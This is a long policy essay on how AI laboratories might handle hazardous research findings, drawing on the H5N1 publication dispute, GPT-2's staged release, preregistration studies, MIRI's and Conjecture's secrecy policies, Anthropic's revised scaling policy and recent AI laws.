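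When a laboratory hides safety work, for whatever reason, other laboratories may release models that the work would have made safer. Different teams waste time solving the same problem, and outside researchers may neglect an obvious question because they assume a company is already working on it. One possible benefit is that each company has to employ its own safety researchers, who may understand their methods better because they developed them.

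An intermediary could help laboratories share work they don't want to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From what the Forum has made public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for making models safer, and it isn't clear how binding it is.

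The post also proposes that outside auditors read laboratories' unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then judge whether each laboratory was withholding research to protect the public or its own profits, and certify the laboratories that met a basic standard of openness.

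## Debating the rules in public

An auditor can check whether a laboratory follows its own rules, but the rules may still be bad. The laboratory wrote them, chose the panel that applies them and paid the outsiders who reviewed them. Public debate brings in people the laboratory would never have thought to ask. For example, a dissident whose government could use a new filtering method bears some of the risk but has no seat on any laboratory's panel.

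Debate can also help laboratories agree on a common standard. If one laboratory restricts any finding that saves 10% of computing power and another restricts only those that save 50%, the second will publish much of what the first withholds. People also accept restrictions more readily when they have heard the reasons. Some junior researchers in biosecurity have complained that they had to defer to senior colleagues who considered their reasoning too sensitive to share, and that outsiders distrusted policy advice based on undisclosed reasoning.

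### Kosoy's call for a policy

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, asked for a public debate about such rules in September 2020. She wrote that organisations might already have private rules, but that as far as she knew they didn't discuss or coordinate them. Even sensible rules can add up to a bad outcome if everyone writes them separately. She wanted the alignment community to agree on which results to publish, where to go for advice and what to do with everything else, or at least to agree on a range of reasonable policies.

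One commenter doubted that a comprehensive policy was possible, because new insights are almost by definition unexpected, and suggested that researchers discuss each case with a few senior colleagues. Kosoy thought general guidance could still help. She suggested rating a result by how far it goes towards supplying something that advanced AI still lacks, how close it is to a practical method, and how surprising it is. But a list of what advanced AI lacks might be hazardous, and keeping it secret would make it much harder to debate.

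Another commenter proposed a simple rule. If humanity needs a certain amount of alignment progress before a certain amount of capabilities progress, and nobody knows either amount, researchers should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than the ratio for all future research. Kosoy replied publicly that comparing a result only with the rest of the world's work can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the world will add 10 units of alignment and 100 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.1, and a careful team's other results will add 10 of each. The ratio for everything together is 20 ÷ 110, or about 0.18. If the team then finds something with a ratio of 0.12, publishing it would lower the overall ratio, so the team should keep it private. A team that compared it only with the rest of the world's 0.1 would wrongly publish it.

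The sharpest disagreement was about who should take part in setting the guidelines. A critic argued that outsiders who push guidelines on a field make its members defensive. The critic also said the wider machine-learning community had to be involved because it would feel the effects of what alignment researchers decided to withhold from the public. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for others who shared her concerns. Most machine-learning researchers didn't share her assumptions about the danger. She thought most of their work was actively harmful and wanted to keep some results from them.

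The strongest version of Kosoy's position is that a group can't sensibly ask people to help design a restriction on themselves, especially if they don't believe in the danger. Nobody needs a stranger's permission to keep their own idea private, and a small group that agrees on the risk can write a usable rule while a larger one is still arguing about whether the risk exists. The critic's best argument is that alignment researchers produce only a small part of what makes AI more capable. A rule that covers only them leaves most of the danger in place, and they will need other researchers' goodwill when they want a broader rule. Engineers who build commercial systems also know better than theorists how quickly a company could use a result.

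Kosoy's argument is stronger for a team's own unpublished results, while the critic's is stronger for rules that a conference, journal or funder will apply to everyone. Neither said much about people outside research, who would bear most of the harm from a serious mistake.

Kosoy accepted that nobody could enforce her guidelines, but suggested that people who pledged to follow them would earn more trust, and perhaps access to unpublished work. Another participant preferred to offer "guidance, options, and resources", such as a list of trusted people who would give confidential advice. The debate produced no common policy. When Conjecture published its internal rules 22 months later, with feedback from Kosoy and others, it noted that very few forum posts had tried to turn the discussion into something an organisation could follow.

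### The bird-flu papers

The best-documented public dispute over a dangerous finding comes from virology. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a good model for how flu spreads between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had achieved something similar by putting a mutated H5N1 gene into a milder virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

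Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes what followed. That October the two manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. Its members reviewed them for more than five weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding over 24 hours of conference calls. In November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended a restriction until then. One member, Arturo Casadevall, disliked redaction but came to believe that others could repeat the work too easily.

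The recommendation wasn't binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment to leave time for discussion, but it lasted about a year.

Redaction proved unworkable. The director of NIH told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for selective sharing. Countries with outbreaks, such as Indonesia, might also have seen redaction as the United States keeping health information from them, which could have endangered an international agreement on sharing flu viruses. By the time the board met again in late March, its only realistic options were to recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all.

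NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that Fouchier's altered virus didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that the virus seemed as dangerous as its natural parent, and that officials who looked for these mutations might miss others that mattered more. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

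It is hard to tell how much the public argument influenced the reversal. The board had received new data, revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, so it was reasonable for it to change its mind. But Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. Members were also in an awkward position because NIH managed the board, had paid for the research and funded some of their own work. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted to *Nature* that the risk of upsetting his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience.

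The dispute had a clearer effect on the rules. In 2007 the board had recommended federal guidelines for spotting risky projects early, but scientists resisted the extra work and little happened. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the government responded to six months of public controversy by releasing a policy that required agencies to identify and monitor such projects. But the board's acting chair, Paul Keim, pointed out that the new policy didn't require anyone without a stake in the research to review it.

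### US rules up to 2026

The government later ran a separate system for research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a 2024 policy combined the two systems and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. A former NIH contractor who had reviewed the drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

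The replacement policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still be funded, but a single independent body has to review it first. That body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days and must report publicly on its recommendations every year. It may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared that the rules didn't apply. The policy also suggests that journals consider stricter reviews of their own. It doesn't apply to purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

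Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who welcomes the policy, reads it as banning federal money for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he adds that most of the seven categories appeared in the Fink report, a 2004 study by an expert panel. Those categories have therefore survived more than 20 years of argument, although research that falls into one now faces a ban on funding rather than closer scrutiny.

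Other scientists were less pleased. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same report mentions 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance. The policy gives them 180 days, until January 2027, to do so.

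NIH has been more methodical about its separate rules for laboratory safety. Before drafting them, it held six regional listening sessions and opened a website for comments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) then gave the public two months to respond to the draft. People could debate which precautions a type of experiment needs without describing a dangerous new result.

### GPT-2, impact statements and a new journal

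Machine-learning researchers had their own argument over publication in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2. Supporters thought the field should practise caution while the stakes were low. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that academics couldn't check its claims. OpenAI released three larger versions over the following nine months, ending with the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

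OpenAI's announcement gave people an actual decision to debate, and because the release was staged, the debate could still affect the release of the larger models. One participant in the exchange with Kosoy cited OpenAI's approach as proof that options exist between full secrecy and full publication. But OpenAI had chosen its rule before most of the field heard about it, and other developers had no obligation to adopt it.

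In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, including possible harms, and set up an ethics review for papers that raised concerns. A year later it replaced the compulsory statement with checklist questions.

The requirement changed the papers, since authors had to add a statement, but it is much less clear that it changed the research. Authors usually write the statement when the work is finished, and many have already posted a preprint, so the review can come even later than it did for the bird-flu papers. A fair test would compare the projects that researchers chose or abandoned before and after the rule, rather than count thoughtful statements. In 2026, Ball and Hackemann, who wrote about alignment as a tool for censors, were still calling for sincere discussion of dual-use risks in impact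 statements.

A journal can set firmer rules. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the scientific publisher Springer may consult experts, order a special peer review of the risk of misuse, and reject a paper whose risks outweigh its benefits.

The Alignment Journal, where Kosoy is a senior editor, started inviting submissions in 2026. Its published scope and acceptance criteria include no comparable rule. The journal judges papers on whether they are correct, improve understanding and are valuable to alignment researchers. In an early announcement, it promised an ethics review for "demonstrable, immediate harms", but this would probably not catch a theorem that helps somebody build a more capable system two years later. When the journal asked for suggestions, it listed open policy questions, and hazardous findings were not among them.

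The journal also requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, so its editors couldn't keep a dangerous result private. They could still avoid drawing attention to it. The journal shows papers under review on its website, invites researchers to volunteer as reviewers, and plans to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper that explains who should read it. These practices would draw readers to hazardous papers as well as useful ones.

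Under the journal's reproducibility rules, editors and reviewers consider how easily others can repeat the work, and the reviewer's summary should warn readers if code or data is missing. This creates another difficulty, because a team that withheld code for safety would look much like one that hadn't bothered to share it. The journal could let authors give their reasons to an editor in confidence, and let the reviewer state in the summary that an editor had accepted them. It could also advise authors before they post the preprint, when advice can still make a difference.

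### How to debate a hazard without spreading it

People can usually debate a rule by discussing types of findings rather than specific ones. The Fink report did this when it listed types of experiments that deserve scrutiny, such as those that make a vaccine ineffective. LessWrong's page on information hazards, which reproduces Bostrom's typology, likewise asks users to discuss the general phenomenon and leave out actual hazards.

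The class of methods discussed in public has to be broad enough not to reveal the finding. For example, the six researchers who can delete half of what a chatbot stores about a document could ask the public how a laboratory should treat "methods that make models cheaper to run". Many existing methods fit that description, so the question would not give theirs away.

Past cases are useful for testing a draft rule because their details are already public and people can see what happened next. A group could apply its rule to induction heads and H3, GPT-2, and the bird-flu papers, and check whether the rule would have restricted anything harmless or released anything dangerous. Famous cases are unusual, so the group should also include lesser-known papers. It should judge each case using only what people knew at the time.

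Invented cases can cover situations that haven't happened yet. The safest ones describe an effect but not the method, such as "a training change that halves the cost of a model and also makes its reasoning easier to monitor". Participants can argue about who should see such a finding without knowing how to produce it. Nobody should disguise a real secret as an invented case, because readers may recognise it, and the author will struggle to answer questions without adding true details.

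When a decision does depend on the finding itself, a small group with permission to see it can decide and then publish its reasoning. NSABB's report is a good model because it gave the vote and explained the minority's view. It identified the main dispute, which was whether Fouchier's virus was both lethal and able to spread through the air, without listing the mutations. Readers couldn't check the classified briefing, but they could see that the two sides disagreed about a fact as well as about how much risk to accept.

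An AI laboratory's panel could publish something similar once a year. A hypothetical report might read: "We reviewed 40 findings and restricted three, all of which reduced the cost of running models. In one case a member dissented because a competitor had probably found the same thing." If a laboratory restricted only one finding that year, even this might reveal too much, so several laboratories could publish a joint report. The panel should also declare its members' financial interests and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't release.

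### How public debate goes wrong

A debate can draw attention to the hazard even when everyone tries to be careful. When *The Progressive* planned to print the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Many people took this as a sign that the design was at least partly right. Some of the supposed secrets were later found to have already appeared in a students' encyclopedia. The bird-flu dispute had a similar leak. Osterholm wrote to the board that Fouchier had described a further mutation that made the virus both deadly and able to spread through the air. The letter soon reached *Science* and *Nature*. Anyone who read it learned that such a mutation existed, but not what it was.

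People with a stake in the answer may also dominate the debate, because they know the subject best and have the most reason to turn up. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting on the bird-flu papers. Most of those present were academic flu researchers, and they recommended full publication. They may have been right, but people who could have been infected in an accident had little say. In a debate about AI, companies could call every restriction a threat to progress, and alignment researchers could defend the methods they built their careers on. Organisers can pay people with no financial interest in the outcome to attend, publish every participant's funding and ask each side what evidence would change its mind. The 2026 US policy encourages but does not require research institutions to include local community members on their review committees.

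A debate can end too late to affect the decision that prompted it. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, described the board's review as taking place "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By then the experiments were over and Fouchier had already presented the results in Malta. The missed deadline of 2025 caused a different problem by prolonging the suspension of research that may have been harmless.

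An organiser can reduce the delay by announcing a closing date, who will decide after it, and which rule applies until then. A team that already has a dangerous result should follow its existing policy, because the public may need months to agree on a better one, while a competitor could use the result within days.

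## Whether commitments made in advance hold

A handling policy only helps if people still follow it after they learn what they must give up to do so. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers file dated study plans and others have compared those plans with the published papers.

### Switched outcomes in medical trials

A medical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. Researchers who choose which outcomes to report after seeing the data can pick the ones that make the treatment look good, so they have to name their outcomes in a public register before the trial starts. Under CONSORT, a reporting standard that 585 journals had endorsed by 2019, a paper must report all the registered outcomes and declare any changes.

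Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading medical journals enforced the standard, which all five were listed as endorsing. They took all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with its pre-trial protocol, or with the register entry if no such protocol was public. A changed outcome counted as correct if the paper declared the change.

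The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial on average, without labelling them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the standard, and Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of those 58.

| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
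|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter, although it gave readers only two weeks to send one. The *BMJ* formally corrected one paper and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another, but the other 56 papers were not changed.

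Some editors objected to the whole exercise. *Annals* argued that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT allows changes if the paper declares them. The *New England Journal* said it did not have space to report every outcome, though its papers had added new ones. It also denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT.

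The *New England Journal* told reporters that the letters from Goldacre and colleagues contained nine errors. The team rejected all nine but accepted two other corrections to the 756 discrepancies they had identified. They were judging their own work, but they had published all their data for anyone to check. Their sample covers only a few weeks at prestigious journals, and they did not try to show that the switched outcomes harmed patients.

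### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

Psychologists have tried a stricter system, the registered report, in which a journal promises to publish a study after reviewing only its plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An excess of positive results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers picked at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

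The format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many registered reports repeat earlier experiments, and researchers may choose ones they doubt. The first hypothesis in an ordinary paper is also often the one that worked, and the comparison counted partial support as positive.

Ordinary preregistration, where researchers file a plan but no journal promises anything, shows no such gap. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, 69% of the results were positive, against 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies were better planned, with a median sample of 216 people instead of 116, and more than twice as many included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. These percentages cover many results in each paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96% and 44%. Still, the difference between the two systems suggests that a journal's promise has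 more effect than a researcher's.

Researchers also often depart from the plans they file. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or it lacked basic details, such as the planned analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the paper didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

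Neuroscientists have a similar record. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published, preregistered studies of electrical activity in the brain fully followed their plans. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, thought busy researchers saw little point in reporting small changes that they didn't expect to affect the result, and he didn't suspect fraud.

There is less evidence about alignment researchers. In Navaie's small pilot study, nine out of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met his standard for complete reporting.

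### What carries over to handling policies

A laboratory could drift away from its handling policy in the same way. Its panel might meet after three weeks instead of two, or the access list might grow by one trusted person, and nobody records the change. One of the psychology papers shows how to handle small departures well. The researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported the mistake. A team can likewise log every departure from its handling policy, with the date and the reason, and show the log to the outside arbiter.

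The medical journals also show that a public plan achieves little if nobody has to act on a breach. Anyone could have compared the trials with their plans, but checking one trial took one to seven hours. When Goldacre and colleagues did check them, the editors who had approved the papers decided whether readers would learn the results.

But these studies measure honest reporting, and a handling policy mostly requires restraint. A journal can correct a misleading paper years later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once people have copied it. A laboratory that follows its rules 95% of the time may still break them for the finding where restraint matters most.

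The temptations also differ, because preregistration requires researchers to report results they would rather hide, while a handling policy may require them to hide a result that would make their careers. Outsiders can usually see an improper release, but they have no paper to compare with the plan if a director hides a harmless finding. The psychology studies don't show that 24 out of 27 laboratories will break their handling rules.

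### MIRI's eight years of default secrecy

The longest-running experiment with restraint in alignment research began in November 2018 at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the rule, under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

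Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, gave several reasons for keeping its research private by default. The institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and he thought resolving one could unexpectedly show people how to build more capable systems. Some researchers had started to avoid ideas because they would have to work out whether each one was safe to share. Keeping everything private by default would let them think freely. He also wanted them to spend their time on research instead of explaining early ideas to outsiders.

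Two years later, Soares wrote that the research programme behind the policy had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2020), he meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) adds that most of its other research was also secret by default. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its general views. By the end of 2024, it was hiring people to communicate the risks of AI to the public and study how governments could control AI.

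There is no public sign that MIRI broke its rule. MIRI was also in a good position to keep the rule, because it had donors instead of customers and no product that a withheld result could have improved. Its experience shows that an organisation can withhold results for years when doing so costs it little money.

It is much harder to tell whether the secrecy did any good. The unpublished results may have been dangerous, or they may have been as disappointing as the programme. Outside criticism might have exposed a dead end sooner, but the problem was extremely hard, and the research could easily have failed even if MIRI had published it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's policy would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated very little, since people outside MIRI don't know how many results it withheld or what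 they were.

The change of direction raises another problem, because a policy that requires a decision for each release depends on someone still caring enough to make one. When a programme ends, its researchers move on, and the results can stay secret because nobody has a reason to look at them again. MIRI thought it might reuse some of the ideas in future plans, which was a reason to keep them secret for a while. With a review date, someone would have had to reconsider that decision later.

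### Conjecture after its first product

When Conjecture published its policy in 2022, it wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". It had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and in early 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text program. Critics estimated that about a third of its staff were then working on products.

Conjecture was still using the policy after the product came out. It had moved from interpretability to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited, human-like ways, and it withheld details of the plan under its secrecy rules. Forum users asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it, but the company had not answered them when the critics wrote in 2023.

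Outsiders could not tell from this whether the details were dangerous, commercially valuable or not yet worked out. The critics suggested showing the plan to a few trusted researchers who could judge whether it was promising. They also worried that Conjecture's own staff knew too little about its secret projects to evaluate its strategy.

Little else is publicly known. The long version of the policy on Conjecture's website still has its original date and still includes a promise to write better guidelines for choosing tiers after "some months" of trying the rules. With a review every three months, staff should have discussed the policy about 16 times by August 2026. They may have improved it a great deal in private, or stopped holding the reviews. Conjecture hasn't published a count of restricted projects or said whether anyone has broken the rules.

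### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen when a promise becomes hard to keep. It governs how the company develops and releases models, not how it handles research findings. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

At first the policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. The safeguards took money and effort, but the company did not have to stop.

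Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

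Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a judgement about 2026, but it weakens the case for trusting any similar pledge. It was foreseeable in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and a pledge to pause matters most when they don't. The company at least changed its rule openly instead of breaking it. Its new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead and can't know exactly how advanced its rivals are.

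### What breaks commitments, and some remedies

Competition is the hardest pressure to resist, because it comes from people who never agreed to the rule. If a rival halves its prices a month after the panel restricts the six researchers' method for running chatbots cheaply, their director has a strong reason to loosen the policy. The model policy applies changes only to later results, so this method would stay restricted, but the looser policy would cover the next finding.

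The laboratory can make it harder to weaken its general rules quietly by publishing every version, with a date and a reason for each change, and by waiting 60 days before any looser rule takes effect. This would not have stopped Anthropic, which explained itself in public. But the wait gives employees and funders time to object, and the published versions let them see whether the changes all go in the same direction.

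Laboratories could also make their commitments depend on what rivals do from the start, for example by promising to restrict a type of method as long as three named rivals do the same. Such a promise is weaker, but people have more reason to believe it, because the laboratory doesn't have to break it if a rival pulls out. Lawyers would have to check the wording, since competition law limits what rivals may agree with one another.

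Vague triggers let people abandon a commitment without noticing. OpenAI's charter said that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", which is compatible with almost any amount of publishing. Claesen and colleagues ran into the same problem with study plans that didn't say how many people would take part. A trigger needs a measurable threshold and a named person to check whether it has been met. To test whether the trigger is clear enough, two outsiders can apply it to the same five past papers. If they disagree about more than one, the team should rewrite the trigger.

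Even a precise rule can fail if the person applying it has a stake in the result. Medical editors judged complaints about their own decisions, and at Conjecture the chief executive judges whether a leak was deliberate. An outside arbiter with a veto helps, provided the veto covers changes to the policy as well as decisions about single findings. Otherwise a director who loses an appeal can change the rule. Goldacre and colleagues thought an outside appeals body for journals could be useful, but warned that it might be slow or that interest groups might abuse it. They knew of no evidence on whether such bodies work.

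Secrecy makes the other problems worse, because outsiders can't object to a breach they can't see. Employees can often see it, but may have signed a nondisclosure agreement, as Conjecture's staff do. Every such agreement should let employees report a suspected breach to the arbiter, and reveal the secret itself in the report, without risking their jobs. Formal protection may still not be enough in a small field, where a researcher who complains may need a reference from the person they complained about, so the arbiter should also accept anonymous reports.

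Scheduled release keeps restrictions from lasting just because nobody remembers to lift them. The team gives the arbiter a sealed account of each restricted finding, and the arbiter publishes it after, say, five years unless there are new reasons to wait. If the finding is still dangerous, the arbiter can publish only the fact that it exists and the reasons for withholding it. The team should also name someone to take over its part in these decisions if the project closes. If MIRI had followed such a rule, outsiders would by now know at least how many results it withheld in 2018 and 2019.

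### What the law reaches

Several governments now enforce some commitments by AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that make an important change to their framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about whether it followed its framework. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

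California has therefore made one of the remedies compulsory, but only for a developer's framework, which must be published in dated versions with reasons for any changes. The developer still writes most of the framework itself, so it can drop a pledge as long as it explains why. The fines are also small for companies of this size. If breaking a rule would earn a company $50 million and it had a 50% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine would reduce the expected gain by only $500,000, though bad publicity might cost the company more.

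New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California by requiring independent audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company did what it said it would, which a published framework alone can't.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It exempts models that developers build and use only for scientific research, and it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

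The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that leaves the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president.

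These measures apply to models and to the companies that build or sell them, and none governs who may learn a research finding. The six researchers could publish their method tomorrow or withhold it for ten years without breaking any of them, and no auditor would have to ask whether they had a handling policy. An audit of a large developer might cover such a policy if the company had chosen to include one in its safety framework.

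Ordinary contracts can cover research findings, but they mostly bind the employee. A laboratory can sue an employee who leaks a secret, but an employee usually can't force the laboratory to release a harmless result or even to hold the review it promised.

A funder could correct some of this through its grants. The US government's policy on dangerous pathogen research applies to individual experiments because the government pays for them. A funder of alignment research could likewise require a dated handling policy before the first payment, and withhold the last 20% of the grant until the arbiter confirmed that the team had followed the policy.
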